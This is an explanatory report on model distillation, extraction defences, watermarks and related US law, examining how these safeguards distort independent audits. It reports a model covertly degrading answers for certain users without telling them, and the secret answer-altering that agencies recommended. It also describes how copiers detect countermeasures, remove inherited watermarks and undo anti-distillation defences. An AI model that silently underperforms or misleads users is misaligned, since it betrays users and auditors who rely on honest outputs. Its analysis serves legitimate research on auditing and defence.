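CNAS sorts the signs of copying into four groups. The last column of the table is an inference from how audits work.

| Signal | What suggests copying | How an audit could resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Requests for reasoning, training data or grading at scale | Long series of near-identical test questions, with requests for reasons |
| Identity | New, shared or resold accounts | Accounts opened for one project, or ordinary-looking ones used as a check |
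| Network | Hidden or inconsistent locations | Queries sent through other regions to compare the service there |
| Behaviour | High volume, templates, a quick move to each new model | The same, especially when an evaluator tests a model on its release |

The agencies also advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. An auditor who signs up for a single study and starts sending 7,012 prepared queries would fit that description. Anthropic treats narrow, highly repetitive prompts as warning signs, and a controlled experiment consists of such prompts.

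PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measured the distance from each of a customer's queries to the nearest earlier query that had received the same label. In ordinary use these distances roughly followed a bell curve, but the artificial inputs of known extraction attacks disturbed that pattern. PRADA detected every earlier attack they tested and raised no false alarms on their ordinary traffic, but that traffic contained no audits. An auditor who submits pairs of applicants differing only in postcode produces many tiny distances, so PRADA would probably raise an alarm. An auditor who samples real applicants at random would look much more like an ordinary customer.

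### Rounded and noisy scores

An owner can also make every answer less precise, whoever sends the query. Suppose the lender rounds its probabilities to whole percentages, so that the three queries that copied its model return 62%, 88% and 18%. The earlier calculation then gives a debt limit of 0.244 + 0.749 × income, compared with the true limit of 0.25 + 0.75 × income. The copy is wrong only about applicants whose debt is within 0.007 of the true limit.

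Rounding to the nearest 10% causes a larger error. The answers become 60%, 90% and 20%, and the estimated limit becomes 0.226 + income. For someone with an income of 0.5, this is 0.1 too high. But a thief can compensate with more queries, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they had only decisions.

Rounding probabilities doesn't affect an audit of the parity gap, which uses only decisions. It matters when the auditor tests the effect of one detail. In the earlier example, changing the name on a job application lowered the probability of a "yes" from 54% to 50%. Rounding to whole percentages preserves this change, but rounding to the nearest 10% hides it because both probabilities become 50%.

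An owner can also add random errors. Suppose a lender reverses 10% of its decisions at random. A group with a true approval rate of 60% appears to have a rate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%, while a group with a rate of 50% still appears at 50%. The measured gap is 8 points instead of 10, and an auditor who doesn't know about the errors would report it as the true gap. An auditor who knows about them can divide by 0.8 to correct the estimate, but needs 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many people for the same precision, or about 11,000 instead of 7,012.

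Altered answers hinder the thief to a similar degree. A decision with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so an efficient thief needs roughly twice as many queries. This would give the lender little protection, since twice a few dozen queries is still a small number. The lender also can't reverse its decisions on real applicants without wronging them. If it added errors only to queries it believed were tests, it would in effect be giving auditors false answers.

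### Hidden reasoning

Language model developers now put much of their effort into protecting the reasoning a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models learned more about coding and defensive security from exact reasoning than from summaries.

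Anthropic measured the same difference with Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on its full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Hiding the exact reasoning lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points, but the copy could still program well, though how much of that ability came from the summaries depends on what it could do before. The protection may also wear off. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective straight after distillation fail once the copier trains the model further.

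O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. The objection applies to auditors too. A summary helps somewhat, but the auditor has to trust the company's summarising process to keep the important parts.

The technical protections have less obvious drawbacks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the customer sends back with each new message so that Claude can continue from them. The interface now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages have not changed since Claude produced the block. If they have, it returns an error unless the customer has chosen to continue without the affected reasoning. The check applies to every account on the two most capable Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos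 5.2. On several others, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, where Anthropic sees the most abuse.

Anthropic acknowledges that editing an earlier part of a conversation has legitimate uses, such as shortening a long one. An auditor might also do it to test whether an applicant's name, given in the first message, affects a recommendation in the fifth. The cleanest test changes the name and keeps everything else, including the reasoning in between. Under the new rule, the auditor has to drop that reasoning or rerun the whole conversation, and rerunning it may also change the intermediate answers.

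Repeating another auditor's test has also become harder. On four recent Claude models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use the block. If an unlinked account sends the same transcript, the interface discards the reasoning and returns an answer without an error. Anthropic has good reasons for this restriction, which protects private information in leaked transcripts and stops copiers from moving their material to a new account after a ban. But a replication could give a different result only because Claude was missing its earlier reasoning.

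### Anthropic's figures for October 2026

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by "around 90 to 99 percent". The figure refers to reasoning. Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

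Such a reduction in reasoning doesn't reduce what the copies can do by the same amount, as the small difference between full reasoning and summaries shows. Anthropic can also count only the distillers it recognises, so the figure would miss any who had learned to look like ordinary customers.

許 describes the system as having three layers, one of which is restrictions on reasoning. Another is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The last layer discourages repeated attempts. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 it has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so a few legitimate customers pay for answers they don't get. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

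Anthropic says it has lost meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning away distillers. It says the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because illicit distillers are paying customers. It also acknowledges that its defences could prove ineffective if distillers moved to less protected models from other developers.

### Why the average says little about auditors

A false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a filter wrongly blocks. If auditors' requests were typical, a rate of 0.1% would block about 7 of the 7,012 queries in an audit, which would hardly matter. But auditors make up a tiny part of the traffic, so the overall rate could be low even if the filter blocked most of their requests.

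Suppose a service receives a million legitimate requests, 500 of them from auditors. The filter could block all 500 and still have an overall false-positive rate below 0.1%, as long as it blocked fewer than 500 of the other legitimate requests. In general, if auditors send a share a of the legitimate requests, an overall false-positive rate of F guarantees only that the rate for auditors is at most F/a. When a is smaller than F, F/a is greater than 1, so the filter could block every auditor request.

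The filters may flag auditors more often because audits resemble copying, but this is an inference, and nobody has published a false-positive rate for auditors. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 provides better evidence that safeguards of this kind disrupt researchers in general.

The model openly passed requests that looked like distillation, or that concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It answered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on the infrastructure for training large models, itself, but with interventions that made it less effective and were "not visible to the user". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes this description from the system card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic estimated that the interventions would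 affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The small percentage reassured few researchers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a researcher's LessWrong essay written a day after the release, reported that almost none of the many AI safety colleagues asked could tell whether their work would trigger the restriction. This made them very hesitant to use the model. Critics also feared that academics would be unable to benchmark it, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. WinBuzzer (2026) argued that a small share of traffic can still matter because the flags concentrate on people who probe the limits of new models. This matches the arithmetic above, though WinBuzzer gave no breakdown by type of user.

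Anthropic backed down the next evening and promised to make the restriction visible, using the same disclosed switch to Opus 4.8. It told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Researchers avoided a model because they couldn't trust its answers, which is a real harm, but no audit in this episode is known to have produced a wrong result. Such a case would be hard to find. A reader of the LessWrong essay reported that Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint, and that the work was so good that they wouldn't have known without the notice.

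### Answers that change without notice

In a September advisory, three months after Anthropic's reversal, the US agencies recommended much the same method against copiers. They advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make the campaigns less useful to the copiers.

Researchers had already developed ways to do this. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes how to change the probabilities from which a model picks each next token, so that its reasoning is much less useful for training a copy but its own performance stays about the same. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how to modify the reasoning itself for the same purpose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) presents alterations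 designed with their detectability in mind. If a copier can't detect an alteration, an auditor probably can't either. Even if the final answers stay correct, an auditor who studies the reasoning, or who estimates probabilities by repeating a question, is no longer measuring the model's normal behaviour.

If the company mistakes an auditor for a copier and alters a share p of the answers, the measured approval rate can be wrong by up to p, because at most p·n of n answers change from approval to refusal or the reverse. As with a surrogate's errors, the errors in the two groups can add up, so a parity gap can be wrong by up to 2p.

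If the true approval rates for two groups are 50% and 39%, their ratio is 78%, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the company alters 1% of the answers in each group, the auditor may measure 49% and 40%, a ratio of 82%, and the system passes. Sending more queries doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the share of answers that are altered. With 3% altered, an audit designed to be accurate to within 5 points could be off by 11.

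These are the worst cases. If 3% of the answers were altered and those were no better than coin tosses, a gap of 10 points would shrink only to 9.7. But when the auditor is testing what a model can do, the errors all make it look less capable, because the alteration is meant to make answers less useful. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and a safeguard spoils its answers to 30 of the 100, including 18 that it would have solved. The evaluator finds a success rate of 42% and concludes that the model is less dangerous than it is, since anyone who gets the unaltered answers has a model that solves 60%.

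The auditor sees no sign of this and has no independent way to check for it. Zhou and colleagues found that all the cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider require the provider's cooperation.

The best argument for secrecy is that a visible refusal helps people get past a safeguard by showing them which attempts failed. The LessWrong essay makes this argument on Anthropic's behalf, and Anthropic itself warned that visible safeguards might be easier to circumvent and might block more legitimate requests. One commenter on the essay replied that a well-funded competitor would soon learn to recognise weakened answers. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best answers has nothing to compare the weakened ones with.

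The agencies' own evidence supports the sceptic. They write that the campaigns use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. An academic auditor has neither capability, so subtle alterations may fool the auditor for longer than the copiers they are meant to stop. Zhipu's failed attempt to distil Fable's cyber skills suggests that worse answers can deter copying, but Zhipu noticed that the answers were worse.

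### Open refusals and registered auditors

A company can protect its model without misleading auditors if it refuses openly. Suppose an auditor queries a lender about 3,506 people in one group, and the interface approves 1,700, refuses to answer for 50 and rejects the rest. The true number of approvals is between 1,700 and 1,750, or 48.5% to 49.9% of the group. Fifty altered answers could cause the same uncertainty, but with open refusals the auditor knows how large it is and can report it. The auditor can also complain, which gives the company a reason to fix the filter. When Fable 5 was new, the question "What is protein?" made it switch to the weaker model. Because the switch was visible, a journalist at Understanding AI could report it, and within days the question got a normal answer.

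A notice that names the model that answered is nearly as good, provided the auditor discards those answers instead of counting them as the stronger model's. If a company insists on altering answers in secret, it could at least tell auditors afterwards which ones it altered. The auditor could then exclude them and keep the audit valid, but might already have spent the budget.

Registration would prevent more of the mistakes. An auditor could tell the company in advance which accounts belong to the study, and the company could raise those accounts' rate limits and exempt them from the filters. For an audit of a language model, this would add little risk of copying, because a copy would learn very little from a few thousand answers to fairness questions.

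If auditors register their accounts, the company knows who is auditing and may give those accounts better answers than its customers get. Auditors can detect this by comparing the answers with those from ordinary accounts, but only if the company doesn't silently alter answers to suspected copiers. If it does, they can't tell whether a mismatch arose because the registered accounts got better answers or because the ordinary accounts got altered ones. Auditors also need ordinary accounts that the company can't connect to the study, and identity checks that keep out copiers make those accounts harder to open.

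## Watermarks and fingerprints that trace copies

A watermark can help a model's owner show that a rival's model is a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes watermarks as a way for owners to respond to thefts they couldn't prevent. A watermark is a hidden mark the owner puts into the model or its outputs, while a fingerprint is a pattern the model already has. A test for either can miss copies or wrongly flag an honest developer's model, and a stricter test usually reduces one error while increasing the other. A test that flagged every model as a copy would never miss one, as Boenisch points out, but it would be worthless as evidence.

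### Secret inputs with odd answers

One kind of watermark uses secret trigger inputs. Suppose the owner of an image classifier with ten classes wants to mark it.

1. The owner makes 100 unusual images and gives each a random label.
2. The owner adds them to the training data, so that the model memorises the labels.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner sends it the 100 images and counts the matching answers.

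An unrelated model would match about 10 of the labels, and would match 30 or more only about once in 40 million cases. The owner needs only labels from the suspect model.

This works well against a thief who took the weights file, because the memorised labels come with it. Someone who copies the model through its interface probably never sends the trigger images, so the surrogate doesn't learn the odd answers, just as it wouldn't learn a cryptographic backdoor. Boenisch warns that an extracted copy may not carry the mark. The mark has to be in the model's ordinary answers to reach such a copy reliably.

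### A preference for certain tokens

Several words would often do equally well at a given point in a language model's output, so the model's owner can hide a mark in ordinary text through the choice of words. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe KGW, a scheme that later ones built on, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*

1. Before each token, the owner's software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
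2. The software adds a constant to the logit of every green token, and the model then picks its next token as usual.
3. To test a text, the owner recreates the lists with the key and counts the green tokens.

If a green word and a red word are equally likely, a constant of 2 raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. If the red word is nearly certain, at 99.9%, the same constant lowers its probability only to 99.3%, so the watermark rarely introduces a wrong word.

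A surrogate trained on marked answers picks up some of the preference for green tokens. The owner can then look for this preference in the surrogate's own text. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and G of the suspect's T tokens are green, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

Suppose half of all tokens are green, and the suspect model uses them 53% of the time over 10,000 tokens. Then z = (5,300 − 5,000) / √2,500 = 6. An unrelated model would show such a large excess about once in a billion tests. A weaker preference takes much more text to detect. At 50.5%, the owner needs 360,000 tokens to reach the same z.

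Google's Gemini uses a different scheme, SynthID-Text. It draws candidate tokens from the model's normal probabilities and compares them in pairs, using secret scores of 0 or 1 to decide each round. Averaged over all possible scores, every token keeps its normal probability. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models use a version of this method, adopted to comply with the EU AI Act rather than to catch copiers. Anthropic announced this in August 2026, so the text that Alibaba allegedly collected from May to July carries no such mark. Anthropic also says that code generally contains less of the watermark because code often has to be exact, so the mark is probably weaker in much of what copiers want most.

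### What six standard deviations assume

The calculation assumes each token is an independent coin toss, but real text can easily violate this. Suppose a model that was not trained on watermarked text repeats one stock phrase 600 times in 10,000 tokens, and the last token of the phrase happens to be green each time. If half of the other 9,400 tokens are green, the total is again 5,300. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, therefore count each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once. They also leave out combinations that appear in the prompt, because the suspect model could have copied them.

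The owner needs only the suspect's text and the secret key for this test, so outsiders without the key can't repeat it. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, reported in November that most people had no way to test for Claude's mark. Anthropic has promised a detection service. The key is kept secret because a copier with a detector could check whether they had removed the watermark from the text. But a court or regulator then has to trust the owner or appoint someone to hold the key.

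A positive result shows that the suspect model learned from marked text, but it doesn't show how the developer got that text. The developer may have trained on web pages that customers wrote with Claude, or bought examples from people who secretly generated them with Claude. Claude's mark doesn't identify customers, so it can't show which account collected the text. Zhou and colleagues add that researchers have learned to forge some watermarks just by querying the marked model. A forger could put another company's mark into text that an innocent developer later trains on.

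### Whether the mark survives distillation

In 2024, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. When only 5% of this text came from a watermarked model, they could detect the watermark with a p-value below 10^−5. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme from a model that never saw watermarked text.) They had the fine-tuned model's weights, so they could feed it watermarked text and check its prediction at every position. The watermarked model's owner doesn't have to know exactly which texts the copier used. In one test, only 0.1% of the watermarked texts collected by the owner had been in the training data, and the p-value was still around 10^−6.

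When the tester doesn't have the model's weights, detection depends heavily on how many preceding tokens determine the watermark's token lists. Pan and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs, then tested its text a million tokens at a time.

| Preceding tokens used | Median p-value, KGW | Median p-value, SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 10^−25,000 | below 10^−4,000 |
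| 1 | below 10^−2,500 | below 10^−880 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^−23 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The lists for different sequences of preceding tokens are unrelated, so a surrogate can learn the preference only for sequences it has seen often, and longer sequences recur less frequently. The most extreme p-values shouldn't be taken literally, because naively computed p-values become unreliable at around a million tokens, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). Pan and colleagues showed that a copier can remove an inherited watermark while keeping the copied skills.

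Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, detected SynthID-Text in a surrogate even though the mark depended on three preceding tokens. The two results are compatible because the later experiment used the surrogate's weights and the texts it had trained on. With the same access, their own watermark, TextSeal, gave a p-value of 10^−110. The marks didn't make copying less useful. Surrogates trained on marked solutions scored 75% to 80% on school mathematics, compared with 75.5% for one trained on unmarked solutions. The score before training was 64.5%.

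In October 2026, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, presented a stronger test for suspects that reveal only text.

1. The owner collects the suspect's answers to about 1,900 problems in one field, roughly a million tokens in all.
2. The owner has the original model answer other problems in that field, once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
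3. For each set of answers, the owner computes the direction in which training on them would move the parameters of a small, fixed model.
4. The owner removes the parts of these directions that answers from unrelated models also produce.
5. The owner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If a suspect model is not a copy, the real key is no different from a random key and ranks first by chance in one of every 1,000 tests. At that false-alarm rate, the method detected 79% of 1,200 copies when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 text-only test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

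These results are good for a text-only test but too weak to support an accusation on their own. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are copies. At the 45% detection rate, the test would correctly flag four or five of them and wrongly flag about one of the others, so nearly a fifth of the accusations would be false. Matching the one-in-a-billion result above would take about a billion decoy keys.

The copies in this experiment were also unusually easy to catch, since all their distilled training text came from the marked model. When 10% or less of that text was marked, the method did no better than chance. It also found little when the owner tested mathematics copies on code or conversation. In one of Chang and colleagues' own experiments, further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning reduced detection to chance and raised the copies' mathematics scores by up to 4.8 points. This contradicts their claim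 that copiers can escape detection only by giving up the skill they wanted. The mark was still in the weights, and the 2024 test could usually find it there using the original training texts. Owners therefore have a much better chance of catching developers who publish their weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot often do.

A copier may collect only a model's scores, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did for some of its training. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that an evaluator's scores alone can pass a mark to the student model trained on them. The student learns preferences in how it forms answers and approaches problems. These preferences stay detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove them weaken them.

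### Testing for the owner's own texts

An owner who didn't watermark the answers can still test whether a suspect model was trained on them. The owner compares the probabilities the suspect model assigns to texts the owner sent to a suspicious account with those it assigns to similar texts the owner never released. If the released texts get noticeably higher probabilities, the suspect model was probably trained on them. This test is called membership inference. Dataset inference applies the same idea to whole collections, by testing whether a suspect model contains information that could only have come from the owner's private data.

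The released texts and the comparison texts have to be alike in every other way. If the released texts are about algebra and the others are about geometry, a suspect model that is better at algebra will appear to have been trained on the released texts. Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which membership inference on pretraining data did barely better than guessing, and many apparent successes came from such differences. Fine-tuning data is easier to recognise because there is less of it and it contains more repetition. The owner also needs the suspect's probabilities and a record of the released texts, whereas a watermark test can work without either.

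### Answers that make poor training data

Some owners would rather make a copy perform worse than identify it later. Savani and colleagues do this with a small model that stands in for the copier's. The owner finds the change to the stand-in's parameters that would most reduce its mathematical ability, then makes a second version with a slight change in that direction. At each step of text generation, the owner makes the protected model more likely to pick tokens that the second version favours more than the original stand-in does. Training on those tokens pushes the copier's model towards the same loss of ability.

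In their experiment, the protected model still solved 70% of problems, while students trained on its reasoning did worse than before. Making the answers more random could harm students as much, but it reduced the protected model's accuracy to 20%. The protection worked on a student from a different model family than the stand-in. However, Javaheri and colleagues tested the protection with further reinforcement learning, which undid some defences of this kind.

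Correct final answers don't guarantee that the reasoning is still readable. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that evaluations should also measure fluency and usefulness. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) takes a gentler approach by rewriting the reasoning to remove self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which tells readers little but affects how student models learn. An auditor might still want those words, since they can show where a model doubted its answer.

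In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) use a secret key to protect a model's hidden width, which outsiders once recovered from logits. They add noise that depends on the key and the model's internal state. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the outputs. The table shows two versions that hid the width of Mistral-7B, an open model.

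| Change to the logits | Score on a general knowledge test | Distance from the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 0 |
| Noise on a quarter of the logits | 55.28% | 0.14 |
| Softplus, then noise | 56.55% | 0.50 |

The distance is the average total-variation distance, which can't exceed 1. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), keeps the logits in order but compresses the low ones toward 0. If one token has a logit of 10 and 32,000 others each have −5, softplus lowers the top token's probability from 99% to 41%. An auditor who reads probabilities from this interface would correctly identify the model's first choice but greatly underestimate its confidence.

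Boyle and colleagues found that the quality of generated text barely changed, but they used a setting that almost always picks the top token. With ordinary random sampling, the model in this example would pick an unlikely token more than half the time. An owner could sample from the true logits and publish only the altered ones, which would protect users but still mislead auditors. The noise would also make model changes harder to detect from logits.

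### Which model is answering

Auditors can use similar tests to check that an interface serves the model it claims to serve. For an open model, Gao and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing the interface's answers with those of a reference copy. The auditor sends both the same prompts and measures the average similarity of answers within each set and between the two sets. If average similarity is 0.60 and 0.62 within the sets but only 0.50 between them, the difference is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. For identical models it would be close to zero. The auditor can reshuffle the answers between the sets to see how large a difference chance could produce.

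According to Zhou and colleagues, this test found that 11 of 31 interfaces serving Meta's Llama models in 2024 gave answers distributed differently from those of the published weights. A provider might have compressed the model to save money or set it up incorrectly, so a difference doesn't prove fraud. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across various kinds of change, so it can miss a substitution. Later work by Cai and colleagues found that text-based tests need many queries, while small numerical differences between machines interfere with tests based on log-probabilities. An auditor has no reference copy of a closed model and can only compare the interface's current answers with its earlier ones.

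LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that Zhou and colleagues also review, can identify closed models because it compares their answers with known patterns instead of a reference copy. Using specially designed questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy in 8 interactions, even when the application's hidden instructions were unknown. This could help an auditor who suspects that a service is passing requests to someone else's model, as Moonshot allegedly did with Claude. But if an auditor checked 1,000 honest services with 95% accuracy, about 50 would look dishonest, so a mismatch calls for more tests. Attackers can also use LLMmap, because knowing the model lets them choose attacks that already work on it, and eight questions are too few for any practical rate limit to block.

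Watermarks can also protect benchmarks. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes watermarking the questions in a public benchmark so that an evaluator can later check whether a model trained on them. A model that did may score well from memory rather than skill.

### What a text watermark does to an audit

A watermark interferes little with an audit if it leaves the measured behaviour unchanged. Anthropic reports that watermarking does not affect the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers, and Google found no significant difference in users' ratings of Gemini. But those comparisons concern the quality of individual answers, while an audit often measures how frequently a model gives a particular answer.

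Suppose a model answers "yes" to 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, choosing at random for each applicant. Every prompt ends with the same few words, and the watermark applies to the first word of the answer, so the secret scores for "yes" and "no" are the same for every applicant. In the tournament method, if the scores favour "yes" in a round, "yes" wins unless both candidates are "no". That round raises group A's rate to 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

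| Secret scores | Group A | Group B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| One round favours "yes" | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Two rounds favour "yes" | 97% | 94% | 4 points |
| One round favours "no" | 36% | 25% | 11 points |

Averaged over all possible scores, the rates are still 60% and 50%, but this audit would use only one set of scores. Testing more applicants wouldn't change that. Nobody has published such a test on a commercial model, and the effect may be much smaller in practice, especially if the model reasons before it answers. The auditor can check for the effect by repeating part of the audit with several neutral endings to the prompt. If the rates change by more than sampling error, the auditor should vary the ending across the whole audit or ask the company for answers without the watermark for comparison.

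## Contracts and laws on querying

Whether someone may send a particular set of queries depends mostly on a contract, the model owner's terms of service. Customers accept these terms when they open an account, and the terms restrict what they may do with the answers. US law adds other limits, but few courts have had to apply them to copying a model through its interface. In 2026, members of Congress proposed bills that would let the government punish foreign copiers.

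### What the terms forbid

In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" and from trying to reverse engineer its models. Under Anthropic's commercial terms that year, customers could not train competing models or "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". Google's terms for developers using Gemini prohibited attempts to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services". Maldonado (2026) points out in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that such terms differ between companies and change often.

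Estimating a parity gap directly breaks none of these clauses, but building a surrogate is riskier. The small surrogates that Hartmann and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1-mini's scores don't compete with OpenAI in any ordinary sense, so a ban on competing models probably doesn't cover them. But a ban on duplicating a service, read literally, could cover any surrogate built to reproduce the target's decisions, and the case for a breach gets stronger as the surrogate's fidelity rises. Recovering a language model's final layer is reverse engineering on almost any reading.

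Breaking these terms is not in itself a crime. The owner can sue for its losses, which would be hard to show if the auditor published only a percentage. The owner can also end the audit without going to court by closing the account.

### Computer misuse and trade secrets

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a police officer who had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that his reason for looking was irrelevant because that part of the system was open to him. It left undecided whether a contract alone can close off part of a system or a technical barrier is needed.

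In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to audit hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal trial court held that breaking those terms would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, prosecutors also should not charge people for creating fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites. The policy doesn't bind companies, which can still bring civil claims under the Act.

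Someone who keeps querying after a ban has a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation because the defendant kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A distiller who opens new accounts after a ban is in much the same position, and so is an auditor who ignores such a letter.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a closed model's parameters fit that description well. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly allows reverse engineering, so a customer who works out the three parameters of a lender's model from three queries, without deception, may have broken a contract without misappropriating a secret. Using fake accounts changes this, because the Act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret.

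The nearest precedent may be *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor's automated queries collected more than 43 million quotes from a free insurance website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that taking so many could still amount to misappropriating the database behind them. A company that sued a distiller could rely on this reasoning, but it would also have to persuade the court that a skill its model shows in every answer is a secret, which is harder than arguing the same for a database. Maldonado thinks both Acts are probably inadequate against coordinated copying linked to a foreign state.

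### Copyright and the refused exemption

Copyright does little to protect model owners from distillation. The copier takes the model's outputs, not its code or parameters, and US law recognises no copyright in text without a human author. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in the outputs to the customer.

Researchers have worried more about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Getting round a model's safeguards or an account block might count as bypassing such a measure, even if the research is lawful. The Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for one covering research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

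The Librarian of Congress refused the request that October on the Copyright Office's advice. The office found that an exemption wouldn't have solved the researchers' difficulties, because these came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. The refusal didn't make the research illegal, but researchers still faced the same contracts and account bans.

### Washington's measures in 2026

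After the first reports of large distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories, the White House and Congress acted within two days in April. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 to approve H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). The committee adopted one change, which moved duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to H.R. 8283*, 2026).

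The next day the White House science office issued NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The Next Web reported that it commits the government to sharing intelligence about distillation with US AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. Neither changes what a customer may do with a model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy linking distillation to access to advanced chips.

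H.R. 8283 would require the Commerce Department to determine within 180 days which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" and then publish their names. The president could freeze their US property. A committee of agencies would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The vote would cover only attacks made after the first assessment, so the campaigns reported in 2026 could lead to offenders being named publicly and sanctioned, but not to an Entity List vote.

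On August 5, four senators introduced a stricter version, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), and the Senate referred it to the banking committee. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) would require the government to place every identified attacker on the Entity List and freeze its property, even for past campaigns, unless the president certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), understates this by describing the bill as authorising such penalties rather than requiring them.

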